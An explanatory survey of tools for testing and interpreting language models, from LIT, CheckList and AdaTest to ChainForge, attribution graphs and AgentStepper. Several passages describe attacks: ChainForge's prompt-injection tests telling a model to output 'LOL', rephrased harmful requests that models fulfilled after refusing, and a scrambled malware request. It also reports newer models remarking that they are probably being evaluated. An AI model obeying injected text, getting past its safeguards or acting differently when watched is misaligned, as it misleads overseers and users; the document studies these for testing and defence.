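Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that most salience methods don't causally predict a model's behaviour, and recommend them as a guide to what is likely to matter. They also cite mixed evidence about how accurate these methods are. Bastings and colleagues found in 2022 that the best method depends on the model and the task, but suggested the gradient norm as a good default. Madsen and colleagues found in 2023 that the gradient norm did about as well as methods that need more computation on a range of classification tasks.

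### Evaluation and maintenance

The evidence for LIT consists mainly of case studies by its developers. Neither the 2020 paper nor the 2024 one reports a controlled study, and no published experiment appears to compare people using LIT with people using other software. In July 2022, Wexler used PAIR's mailing list for the tool, *lit annoucements*, to invite LIT users to take part in a user study. Ashtari and colleagues, several of whom also worked on LIT, reported in 2023 that people could make sense of salience results while working on a task. However, people can understand a salience map and still draw the wrong conclusion from it, and PAIR warns in its tutorial that users tend to trust salience values too much.

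The tool's scope grew before its releases stopped. According to PAIR's *Releases*, version 0.4 added early support for images and tables, along with the What-If Tool's feature curves and fairness thresholds. (LIT's guide defines equal opportunity as Hardt and colleagues did, without the mistake in the What-If Tool paper.) Version 0.5, released in December 2022, changed "Language" in the name to "Learning" and could handle up to 100,000 examples, compared with about 10,000 in 2020.

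Version 1.1 introduced the prompt maps, and an update soon afterwards supported GPT-2, Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral. Version 1.3, from October 2024, made LIT easier to run on Google's cloud service and added support for Gemini. The gradient maps need access to a network's internals, so they can't work with a model that returns only text.

Google released the latest version, 1.3.1, on 20 December 2024 (*lit-nlp 1.3.1*, 2024). In November 2026, PyPI's *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)* still listed it as current and described the project as "under active development by a small team", although nearly two years had passed without a release. Ecosyste.ms' *lit-nlp* records about 6,600 downloads in a recent month. The built-in support for prompt maps covers models from 2024 or earlier, so users may have to write their own code to connect a newer open model.

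## Errudite, CheckList and AdaTest: from one altered example to a failure rate

When an edit in a tool like LIT makes a model misclassify a film review, the user has found one failure but doesn't know how common such failures are. A run of correct answers is also hard to interpret. If a model fails on a share p of all inputs, the chance of seeing no failures in 30 random tests is (1 − p)^30, which is still 5% when p is 0.095. At the usual 95% confidence level, 30 correct answers rule out only failure rates above about 10%. After n tests without a failure, this limit is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 tests. A single failure in 30 random tests is consistent with a true rate between about 0.1% and 17%.

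These limits hold only for random draws, and people who probe by hand choose their inputs. Suppose a sentiment classifier fails on every message longer than 20 words, and half of a company's customer messages are that long. A tester who types 30 short sentences will see no failures, although the true failure rate is 50%. Hand-picked tests can also make a model look worse than it is, since a determined tester may find a rare phrase that confuses it.

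Between 2019 and 2022, an overlapping group of researchers built three tools that replace the single edit with hundreds of related ones.

### Errudite: rewriting a whole group of errors

*Errudite* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) looked at how ten published papers had analysed the errors of language models. Each analysis covered between 50 and 200 errors sorted by hand, often less than 5% of the total. People who read only errors also can't tell whether the model usually handles similar cases well.

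In Errudite, the user defines a group of examples with a query, which can refer to properties such as the length of a question or whether a phrase names a person. The tool finds every matching example in the dataset and counts how many the model gets right. The group is like a slice in the What-If Tool, except that the user can define it by properties of the language. The user can then write a rule that rewrites every example in the group, and Errudite reruns the model and counts the changed predictions.

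The main example is BiDAF, a 2016 network that answers a question by selecting words from a paragraph of Wikipedia. When asked "Who created the 2005 theme for Doctor Who?", BiDAF selected John Debney, but the paragraph names Murray Gold as the arranger for the 2005 series and Debney as the arranger of a 1996 version. A natural explanation is that BiDAF correctly identifies that the answer should be a person but selects the wrong one because the text mentions other people. Four of the ten experts in the user study proposed a version of this hypothesis on their own.

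A query found 192 errors of this kind, 5.7% of BiDAF's total, in which the model chose a wrong entity of the right type, such as the wrong name, date or number. Someone who read only these errors would find a distractor in every one and might consider the hypothesis confirmed, but Errudite also counts the model's correct answers.

| Group of questions | Answered exactly right |
|---|---|
| All questions | 68% |
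| The correct answer is an entity | 80% |
| The paragraph also contains other entities of that type | 79% |
| The model also chose an entity of that type | 88% |

Wu and colleagues concluded that BiDAF isn't particularly worse when distractors are present. The 88% is weak support for this, because the last condition removes only wrong answers, which has to raise accuracy. The drop from 80% to 79% is more relevant, but it may understate the effect of distractors because the 79% group is part of the 80% group. If nine in ten entity questions had a distractor, the rest would need about 89% accuracy to bring the average to 80%. A better test would compare questions with distractors to questions without them.

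Next, a rule rewrote all 192 errors by replacing the wrong answer in each paragraph with the symbol "#", so "John Debney created a new arrangement" became "# created a new arrangement".

| Prediction after the rewrite | Number of errors |
|---|---|
| Changed to the correct answer | 91 |
| Changed to another wrong answer | 56 |
| Still the same place in the text, now containing "#" | 45 |

Removing the distractor fixed the error in nearly half the cases. When the model gave a new wrong answer instead, it was almost always another entity of the same type. Wu and colleagues took this as evidence that distractors do confuse the model when it fails. In the 45 cases where the prediction didn't change, the model kept choosing a meaningless symbol, so those errors need another explanation.

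The 91 corrections don't prove that distractors caused the errors. Deleting the model's first choice forces it to choose another answer, and the correct answer may often be its second choice, whatever the first was. Applying the same rule to errors in which the model chose an entity of the wrong type would show whether deletion corrects errors more often when the distractor is of the right type. Even if distractors caused all 91 errors, these would be less than 3% of the model's errors.

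Rewriting a group of examples can also show that an explanation for their errors is incomplete. BiDAF answered "1641-1679" to the question of when the chemist John Mayow died, because its software treated the two years as one word. A query for similar cases found 26 errors. A rule that put spaces around the dash applied to 13 of them, and BiDAF then answered only four of those correctly.

### Ten experts and their definitions

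In the user study, ten people who had built question-answering models used Errudite for 90 minutes. They first tried to reproduce error categories that BiDAF's developers had described after sorting 50 errors by hand. One category was "imprecise answer boundaries", where the model selects roughly the right words but too many or too few. One participant counted answers that were off by at most two words on either side, which covered 22.1% of all errors. Another required a high overlap with the correct wording and got 13.8%. The largest group any participant defined covered 45.2%. Participants nevertheless rated their accuracy in matching the original category at 4.8 out of 5 on average.

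A failure rate therefore depends on a definition, and people can use different definitions without noticing. A written query at least lets others see which definition was used.

The participants then explored the model freely and reported 2.1 findings each on average. They strongly agreed that Errudite made this easier (4.9 out of 5), but there was no comparison group. They rated the query language more useful than the rewrite rules (4.8 against 3.6), and a few worried that the edits might have side effects. Replacing a name with "#", for example, produces a sentence unlike ordinary English. *iSEA* (2022) objected that users have to guess the cause of the errors before they can write a query, and presented a tool that searches for error-prone groups automatically.

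### CheckList: three kinds of test

Errudite's queries can only find cases already in the dataset. CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) presented in *Beyond Accuracy*, helps people write new ones. It gives the user a list of abilities to consider, such as handling negation, names, typos and the order of events, and three ways to test each.

| Test | What the user specifies | Example for a sentiment classifier |
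|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | The correct answer to a simple input | "The food is not poor" should be positive or neutral |
| Invariance | An edit that should not change the answer | Replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet |
| Directional expectation | The direction in which an edit may move the score | Adding "You are lame" should not make a tweet more positive |

Invariance and directional tests compare two predictions, so they work on texts that nobody has labelled.

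Users can write a template instead of single sentences. The template "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}", with two negations, three verbs and four things, gives 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 sentences. A language model can suggest words to fill a gap. For "I really ___ the flight", it suggests "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", which the user then sorts into positive and negative.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the sentiment services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were selling in November 2019. These are some of the failure rates.

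| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100% | 90.4% | 100% |
| "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | 41.0% | 36.6% | 42.2% |
| Changing a place name | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Adding a negative phrase | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |

Each row covers many sentences like the example. The place-name test counts a failure only if the label changes and the probability moves by more than 0.1, to exclude trivial changes.

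Templates can also help distinguish between explanations that all fit a single example. One test gave a question-answering model the sentence "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and the question "Who is a doctor?" Over many pairs of names, the model wrongly picked the man 89.1% of the time. When the man was the doctor, it failed only 3.2% of the time. If the model were simply ignoring "not", the two rates should be similar. The pattern reversed with "secretary", where the model failed 4.0% of the time when the woman was the secretary and 60.5% when the man was.

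The percentages apply only to the template's sentences, which aren't a random sample of real messages, so Google's 54.2% doesn't mean that its service got half of its customers' negations wrong. The sentences also resemble one another, so if a model mishandles "isn't", every sentence with "isn't" may fail for the same reason. Passing 300 variants of one template is therefore much weaker evidence than passing 300 random messages, and the 3/n limit doesn't apply.

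### What helped the testers

Ribeiro and colleagues ran an experiment with 18 people who had at least intermediate experience with language models. Each had two hours, including instructions, to find faults in a model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Six worked unaided, six received the list of abilities, and six received the list plus the templates and word suggestions. The table gives averages per person.

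| | Unaided | List of abilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Abilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth investigating | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the increase in bugs found came with the list, which takes almost no effort to provide. Templates multiplied the number of cases by about 40 but added less than one bug per person, a small difference for groups of six. Participants rated the severity of their own bugs, but a new person who re-rated them reached nearly the same totals.

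The team behind Microsoft's sentiment service also tried CheckList for about five hours. They thought of roughly 30 tests and implemented about 20 with the researchers' help. They found many previously unknown bugs in a product that they and their customers had already tested extensively.

### AdaTest: a language model proposes and a person selects

CheckList's users still have to think of the tests. In *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022) gave most of that work to GPT-3, then a leading language model. Their tool, AdaTest, repeats four steps:

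1. It puts about seven existing tests on a topic into a prompt, and GPT-3 writes dozens of similar ones.
2. It runs these on the model under test and sorts them by how badly the model fails.
3. The user looks at the top few, discards the invalid ones and saves the good ones.
4. The saved tests go into the next prompt, so later suggestions come closer to failures.

One user started with "This is not good", which a sentiment classifier scored 0 for positive sentiment. The next suggestions were similar complaints about particular foods, and the score rose to 0.28 for one about pizza, 0.6 for one about Thai escargot and 0.94 for "I didn't think the eggs were very good". The first result was correct and gave no sign of a problem, but the sequence led to a clear failure.

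Ten experts used AdaTest and CheckList for eight minutes per task, with matching interfaces that showed the model's scores immediately. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList.

A second experiment compared AdaTest with probing by hand. Twenty-four people with no technical background looked for harmless political statements that a comment filter would label toxic. They first typed their own statements for five minutes, with the score updating at every keystroke, then used AdaTest for ten minutes. They found about ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. Practice could explain some of the increase, because AdaTest always came second, but Ribeiro and Lundberg estimated that it could account for at most a 2.5-fold increase.

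The participants wrote statements for their own political side and for the opposing one. Other people from each side then judged whether they might post the statements themselves. Statements by people imitating the other side were accepted half as often as those by its members, so a tester's guess about what another group would write is a poor substitute for asking that group.

AdaTest searches for failures, so its results can't provide a failure rate. If 60 of a user's 80 saved tests fail, the 75% reflects how well the search worked rather than how often the model fails. The saved tests can still be reused as a checklist for the next version of the model. Rastogi and colleagues later added reusable prompts to AdaTest so that auditors could tell the language model what kind of test to write.

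### Automating the tester

The most thorough successor is Bloom, an Anthropic program that also takes over the selecting (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025). The user describes a behaviour, such as a model favouring its own work when it should judge neutrally. Language models then work out what the behaviour would look like, invent scenarios, play the user in each conversation, and score every transcript from 1 to 10. Bloom turns these scores back into a rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7. The team measured four behaviours in 16 models, with three sets of 100 conversations for each pairing of behaviour and model, and needed only a few days to design and generate the tests.

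To test Bloom, Gupta and colleagues instructed models to show ten odd behaviours, such as growing steadily more cheerful, and compared them with the same models without the instruction. Bloom told the two apart for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed just as often. On 40 transcripts, the best judge's scores also agreed well with people's, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement).

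*AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) automates tests for customer-service agents, whose instructions contain many exact conditions. For example, an airline's agent might have to keep all flights in a booking in the same cabin class. The program talks to the agent, extracts such conditions from the agent's replies, and writes a test for each. It then alters the tests with instructions like "omit one required input", using earlier results to choose the next instruction. In the airline example, an altered test might ask the agent to move only one of two flights to economy.

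### Blind spots in the generated tests

Templates and model-written cases have blind spots too. In CheckList's tests, Microsoft's service failed on 4% of clearly positive sentences and 0% of negated positive ones, but people using AdaTest later found many failures on the same topics. For example, the service correctly labelled "I really liked this place" as positive but labelled "I really like this place" as neutral. CheckList's fairness tests, with sentences like "I am a black woman", had revealed no problem, but testing with AdaTest soon showed that the service labelled "I am a racial minority" as negative. Ribeiro and colleagues had warned that passing their simple tests didn't make a model fair.

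Model-written tests vary with the model that writes them, and Bloom's measured rates shifted substantially when different models held its conversations. With GPT-5, the instructed cheerfulness raised the average score by only about 1 point, compared with about 6 for the other models. A user who had tried only GPT-5 could have concluded that the behaviour was nearly absent. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how common most of these behaviours are, so most of Bloom's rates cannot be checked against a true rate.

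Planting known faults is one way to measure what a set of tests misses. Lin and colleagues put eight faults into an airline agent and eight into a retail agent. Their tests caught all eight airline faults but only four of the retail faults. An earlier program caught five and two, though with fewer than a third as many tests. Planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, but these results show that a model could pass hundreds of generated tests and still break half of the altered rules.

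Automated tests can also report false failures. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) applied 36 rules, many of them like CheckList's invariance tests, to three language models. In 561,267 runs, the models broke the rules 18% of the time on average. The researchers checked 937 of these violations by hand. The share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the rule and the task, according to *LLMORPH* (2026), which presents their software. If 70% of the reported failures were false alarms, a failure rate of 18% would fall to 5.4%.

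False alarms were even more common in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, by Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026). They altered harmful requests and looked for cases in which Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 refused the original but complied with the altered version. Automated classifiers flagged 312 such cases. People confirmed that in only 19 of these (6.1%) the altered request was still harmful and the model had fulfilled it. The classifiers may have missed other failures, so the true number could be higher.

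Models may also behave differently when they notice that they are being tested. Gupta and colleagues often saw newer Claude models remark that they were probably in an evaluation. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) updated a companion program that explores a model's behaviour more broadly, adding measures to make the scenarios more realistic. Requests drawn at random from real use would be more convincing to the model and would also justify the 3/n limit, but outside testers rarely have access to them.

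## Tools for large language models: varying prompts and tracing their effects

When a user lowers a patient's glucose in a diabetes classifier and the score drops, the edit caused the drop, because the classifier always gives the same score for the same input. A large language model, however, can produce a different answer each time it is given the same prompt. The model computes a probability for every possible next token. The program running it usually uses these probabilities to draw one token at random, then adds it to the text and runs the model again.

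A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time it runs, so a changed answer is weak evidence that an edit had an effect. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time. If a user adds a comma that has no effect, the answers before and after the edit will still differ with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. To find out whether the comma matters, the user has to run both versions many times and compare how often each one produces "yes".

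Many programs let users turn off random sampling, so that the model always picks the most likely token. But this can hide large effects and exaggerate small ones. An edit that lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.55 would leave the answer unchanged, while one that lowers it from 0.51 to 0.49 would change it.

Prompts don't have fixed features, such as age or glucose, that a tool can put on sliders, and the output can be several paragraphs of text rather than a number between 0 and 1. So someone has to define what varies and what counts as a good answer.

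### ChainForge: templates, models and scores

*ChainForge* (Arawjo, Swoopes and colleagues, 2023) presented a free program that lets people vary prompts and score the responses, mostly without code. The user writes a prompt template with variables in braces and lists values for each variable. ChainForge fills in every combination, sends the resulting prompts to several models at once, scores the responses and plots the scores. Each step is a box on the screen, with lines showing where its output goes, so one screenshot can show a whole experiment.

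The main example is a developer building a writing assistant whose users will highlight text and click a button to expand, shorten or rewrite it. The developer worries about prompt injection, in which the highlighted text contains instructions that the model follows instead of the developer's. The prompt template has one variable for the command and one for the text. The developer tests three commands, one per button, with four texts that try to make the model ignore the command and output only "LOL". A line of code checks whether each response starts with "LOL", and a chart shows how often the attack worked on each of four models.

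The example uses a fictional developer but reports real scores. Of these 2023 models, GPT-4 resisted the attacks best, with GPT-3.5 not far behind. The experiment took 15 minutes to build.

The number of responses is

(prompts) × (models) × (responses per prompt) × max(1, chat histories).

The last factor matters only when the prompts continue earlier conversations. In the example, three commands and four texts combine into 12 prompts. Collecting three responses to each prompt from each of four models gives 144 responses.

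The number of responses grows quickly. An experiment with 3 templates, 10 values for one variable, 4 models and 5 samples per prompt produces 3 × 10 × 4 × 5 = 600 responses. ChainForge saves every response and sends only the queries it has not already run, so some additions to an experiment require far fewer new queries than others.

| Experiment | Total responses | New responses needed |
|---|---|---|
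| 3 templates × 10 values × 4 models × 5 samples | 600 | 600 |
| The same with a fifth model | 750 | 150 |
| The same with a fourth template | 800 | 200 |
| The same with a second variable of 10 values in every template | 6,000 | 6,000 |

The last row needs 6,000 new responses because the second variable changes every prompt. Combining every value with every other would be pointless for some variables, such as ten questions that each have their own correct answer. Users can put such values in a table, and ChainForge keeps the values in each row together.

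Users are unlikely to read 600 responses, so they need a reliable way to score them automatically. They can choose a simple text check, write a short piece of code, or ask another language model to do the scoring. A text check is consistent but literal, so in the injection example it would count a response that began "Sure! LOL" as a failed attack. A language model can handle varied wording but makes its own mistakes. One participant in the user study asked GPT-4 how various additives would change the conductivity of a polymer, then used a language model to extract the number from each answer. The scorer sometimes included the units, so the participant had to revise its prompt as well.

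### Seven successes in ten against five in ten

Two equally good prompts can easily get different scores when each is tested on only a few responses. For example, prompt A might give a good answer 7 times in 10 and prompt B 5 times in 10. If both prompts really had a success rate of 60%, two sets of ten responses would still differ by at least two successes 49% of the time.

With n responses per prompt and observed success rates p_A and p_B, an approximate 95% interval for the true difference is

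(p_A − p_B) ± 1.96 × √(p_A(1 − p_A)/n + p_B(1 − p_B)/n).

| Responses per prompt | Successes for A and B | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 and 5 | −0.22 to 0.62 |
| 50 | 35 and 25 | 0.01 to 0.39 |
| 200 | 140 and 100 | 0.11 to 0.29 |

With ten responses each, A could be much better than B or considerably worse. With 200 each, A is very probably better.

The 600-response experiment has 200 responses per template, but they come from only ten values. If the values are ten customer emails, each email accounts for 20 of the 200 responses, and one oddly formatted email could produce much of the difference between two templates. The interval in the table assumes independent responses, so here it would be too narrow for a claim about customer emails in general. Adding emails would help more than drawing more samples for the same ten.

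Comparing many combinations also raises the chance that one scores well by luck. Three templates and four models make 12 combinations. If all 12 had a true success rate of 60% and a user looked at ten responses from each, there would be a 43% chance that at least one combination succeeded on 9 or 10 of them. A user who picks the winner from a chart should therefore test it again on new inputs.

Arawjo and colleagues designed ChainForge for quick tests and didn't intend them to meet the standard of a published evaluation. But the tool makes it easy to repeat a prompt, since the user only has to raise the number of responses per prompt.

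### What people did with ChainForge

Arawjo and colleagues watched 21 people use ChainForge in 75-minute sessions that included a short introduction. In the first task, participants chose a model for rewriting emails in a more professional tone. They all saw the same saved responses from three models, in the same order. Eight chose Google's PaLM 2, seven chose GPT-4 and six chose Anthropic's Claude 2.

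Random sampling can't explain this disagreement, because the responses were identical. Participants noticed similar things about the models but wanted different things from an email, so more samples wouldn't have settled the question. One praised PaLM 2 for its long emails, and another rejected it because they were too long. The written criteria required the email and nothing else. Claude 2 broke this rule by adding explanations, yet some participants preferred it partly for that reason.

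Participants then investigated questions of their own. A graduate student from Indonesia asked several models what share of Indonesians go to university, once in English and once in Indonesian. GPT-3.5 gave different figures in the two languages, and the figures the student checked didn't match the official statistics. The student then asked for figures from Indonesia's statistics agency by name. GPT-3.5 and Claude refused when the question was in English but gave numbers when it was in Indonesian. A chat with one model in one language would not have revealed this pattern. Its presence in both models suggests that the language mattered, although repeating each question would have given better evidence.

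About half of the participants never moved from trying out prompts to setting up a systematic test. Even an expert programmer who had done research on image-generating models built a complete pipeline, with a template, a scorer and a chart, and then sent only one prompt through it. When participants had to write alternative prompts for the email task, 13 of the 21 just made small changes to the one they had received. Users still have to think of prompts that differ in interesting ways, even when a program can run thousands of combinations.

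Participants gave ChainForge an average rating of 4.19 out of 5, and 15 said the session had affected their understanding of AI. The study had no comparison group and did not test that understanding, and a researcher was there to help whenever someone got stuck.

The team also interviewed eight people who had found ChainForge on their own. Two had only adapted its code for another project. Five used it to develop ways of processing data with language models, which its designers hadn't anticipated. One of these five wanted to clean a spreadsheet column and concluded that the models weren't reliable enough. Another found that neither of the OpenAI models they tried could extract podcast information well enough. These results were useful because both people learned this before building anything around the models. But the interviewees were volunteers who already used the program, so the interviews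 provide little information about people who tried it and gave up.

### Transformer Explainer: a small model in the browser

ChainForge is a black-box tool, so it can show that a prompt changes the answers but not what happens inside the model. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) is a web page for beginners that shows the steps between prompt and answer. It runs GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, in the user's browser. Users can enter whatever they like and see the display change, as on Harley's digit canvas.

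The page first splits the text into tokens, so "Data visualization empowers" becomes "Data", "visualization", "em" and "powers". It then shows each token's vector passing through a series of similar blocks. In each block, attention moves information between tokens. The network computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and the ones before it, then combines their values, giving more weight to better matches. The block then processes each token separately in a small network called an MLP. After the last block, the page lists the most likely next tokens with their probabilities. Users can open a block to see the calculations.

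A slider controls the temperature, which sets how random the choice of the next token is. If token i has the sum z_i and the temperature is T, its probability is

p_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ e^(z_j/T), added up over all tokens j.

Suppose that only three tokens are possible and their sums are 2, 1 and 0.

| Temperature | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
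| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely but never changes the tokens' ranking by probability. Cho and colleagues want users to see that temperature, often called a "creativity" setting, only reshapes these probabilities.

Users can also limit the choice to the k most likely tokens, or to the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least p. At a temperature of 1, setting either k to 2 or p to 0.9 would remove the third token and leave the other two with probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27.

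In an experiment with 90 people, those who used Transformer Explainer understood the concepts better than those who learned from a blog post and a video. The page also includes a step-by-step written guide, so the advantage may not come from the interaction alone. More than 490,000 people have used the page. Its creators chose GPT-2 because it is fast, well known and similar in structure to later models. A user can learn how a transformer computes, but GPT-2's answers are a poor guide to how a model from 2026 would answer the same prompt.

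### Attribution graphs and the substitute model

Transformer Explainer shows GPT-2's vectors, but the numbers in them don't have obvious meanings. A single unit in a language model typically responds to many unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a substitute whose units are easier to interpret, to stand in for part of the model.

Researchers call these units of the substitute "features", but "internal features" is clearer because it distinguishes them from input features such as age or glucose. Each internal feature is active for only a few kinds of text and often corresponds to something people can name, such as Texas. Researchers name it by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

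The substitute replaces the MLPs and leaves the attention as it is. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

Σ over layers of ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ × (a penalty for active internal features).

Here y is the output of the original MLP in a layer, ŷ is the substitute's output, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The first term makes the substitute imitate the model. The second keeps most internal features inactive, so people have fewer to examine. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, the largest substitute had 30 million internal features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

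Ameisen and colleagues tested the best substitute for a smaller, 18-layer model on varied prompts, and the substitute's most likely next token matched the original's 50% of the time. They excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident, so the match on ordinary text could be better.

To study one prompt, they add an error term wherever ŷ differs from y and copy the attention weights that the original model used for that prompt. These changes guarantee that the substitute's output matches the original's exactly, so the match isn't evidence that the substitute computes the output in the same way.

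An attribution graph shows which parts of this corrected substitute contributed to the next token. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active internal features, the errors and the candidate next tokens. The strength of the line from one internal feature to another is the first feature's activation times a weight. Here is an invented example for a feature that represents Texas.

| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution to "Texas" |
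|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "state" | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Error | | | 0.4 |
| Total | | | 3.0 |

"Dallas" provides two-thirds of the total, and the error provides 13%. Nobody can trace that 13% further back, because an error node has no incoming lines.

Each graph covers one prompt and the prediction of one next token, so a complete account of a 200-token answer would need 200 graphs. The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of lines, so a program removes the nodes and lines that contribute least. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

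In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for making these graphs. It also announced a page on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, where people can make the graphs without writing code. The user types a prompt and gets a graph. Clicking on a node shows its strongest connections and, for an internal feature, the texts that activate it. The user can then label nodes, group similar ones and save the important ones in a smaller diagram. In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe the software behind the page, which they had tested on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

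### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completed with "Austin". The model might have first identified Texas as the state and then retrieved its capital, or it might have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences in its training data.

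The graph contained both routes to "Austin". In one, internal features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". In the other, the Dallas features contributed to "Austin" more directly.

If a user replaces "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt and the answer becomes "Sacramento", the user can't easily tell whether the model identified California first or recalled a memorised link between the two cities. Editing the model's internal features can test the California step by itself. Lindsey and colleagues left "Dallas" in the prompt, suppressed the features for Texas and activated the features for California that they had found with the Oakland prompt. The model answered "Sacramento". Because the prompt contained no Californian city, a memorised link from city to capital can't explain the result.

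Suppressing the internal features for Dallas also weakened those for Texas but hardly affected those for naming a capital, as expected from the graph. These edits are good evidence that the model can use Texas as an intermediate step here. They don't show how much the direct route contributes, or whether the model handles similar questions the same way.

Unlike a prompt edit, an internal edit can create a combination of activations that no text would produce. Lindsey and colleagues set internal features to negative multiples of their original values, which is a much stronger change than switching them off. They also needed larger edits to change the answer when they replaced Texas with some places that aren't US states. A strong enough edit might make the model reach an answer by a route it doesn't normally use. NLIZE's users faced a similar problem when they changed attention weights by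 hand.

Visitors to Neuronpedia can run this kind of test themselves. Lin (2025) announced in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* that users could now change internal features from the graph page, and tried the Dallas prompt on a small open model.

| Change to the internal features | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| None | Austin |
| Suppress "Texas" | Albany |
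| Suppress "capital" | Texas |
| Add "California" | Sacramento |

The second row is informative because the model still named a state capital, though the wrong one. Lin called the results strong evidence for the two-step explanation but not proof.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes. Users should therefore not expect a result like the Dallas one from most new prompts.

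Attention causes many of the failures. The graph copies the model's attention weights without explaining them, so it can show that information moved from one token to another but not why. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph mostly traced the correct answer, "B", back to the "B" in the question. It didn't show how the model had picked 1945, which was the part that needed explaining. Neuronpedia has since added graphs from OpenMOSS, a research team at Fudan University, that trace attention as well.

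Errors can also make up most of a graph. When the team gave the model a request for malware in scrambled capital letters, it refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from. This is a serious gap for safety testing, since people who try to get around a model's safeguards often write unusual prompts. Salience maps for prompts would still shade the words that influenced the refusal, though they wouldn't explain it either.

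A readable graph is still only a hypothesis about the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues switched off one internal feature and measured the effect on another, the effect had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graph (1 would be perfect agreement). Predictions became much worse over many layers. The features' labels can also be wrong. Labels were easy to check for addition because the team could test every two-digit sum, and some turned out to be incorrect. For example, the team had mistaken a feature that detects a 6 plus a 9 for one that detects any sum ending in 5.

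The tools need access to a model's internals, so outsiders can't use them on closed models. In late November 2026, Neuronpedia listed dozens of open models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and several from Google's Gemma 4 family. The list covers all the site's tools, so a model on it may not have attribution graphs. In August 2025, graphs for one of the two models then available were also limited to 64 tokens, far fewer than an ordinary chatbot conversation contains.

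### Pausing an agent and editing its next step

*AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) cites average lengths from 23,000 to 1.2 million tokens per run for different programming agents. During a run, a program repeatedly sends a prompt to the language model, runs a tool to carry out the action the model proposes, and adds the tool's output to the next prompt. A mistake in step 5 may not cause visible trouble until step 40.

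AgentStepper adapts the debugger, a standard tool for programmers, to this loop. The user can pause the agent before or after each prompt and each use of a tool, then edit what comes next in one of four ways.

| What the user edits | What the edit can test |
|---|---|
| The prompt | Whether different instructions change the model's behaviour |
| The model's reply | How the surrounding program handles another reply |
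| The action | What happens if the agent uses another tool or other settings |
| The tool's output | How the agent responds to, say, an error message |

AgentStepper shows the agent's exchange with the model and its exchange with the tools side by side, with a one-sentence summary of each message. A language model writes these summaries, so users may have to open the full message to check them. AgentStepper also records every change the agent makes to the code, including those it later reverses. Connecting it to three existing agents required changing 39 to 42 lines of code for each agent.

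Hutter and Pradel tested it with 12 people. One group used AgentStepper, and the other read the raw logs with any software they liked.

| Measure | Raw logs | AgentStepper |
|---|---|---|
| Score on questions about a run | 64% | 67% |
| Success at finding a bug in the agent's program | 17% | 60% |
| Frustration, out of 7 | 5.4 | 2.4 |

The first difference is too small to support a conclusion with so few participants. The second is large, but the estimate is imprecise. Participants worked from recordings of runs that had already gone wrong, so the study mainly tested the display. It doesn't show whether pausing and editing a live agent helps people find bugs.

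Random sampling also complicates live editing. If an agent fails, then succeeds after a user goes back and edits step 5, it might have succeeded on a second try without the edit. A fair test would continue from step 5 several times with the edit and several times without it. According to *AgentGUI* (2026), an earlier tool called AGDebugger lets users edit messages and reset a team of agents, which suits this kind of comparison.

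*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) applies the same idea to ordinary conversations. Its method, Turn Surgery, changes one of the model's replies in a finished conversation and then replays the user's later messages. Keeping those messages fixed isolates the effect of the changed reply, but they may no longer fit the conversation. For example, the user's next message might be "Why the second option?" when the new reply contains only one option.

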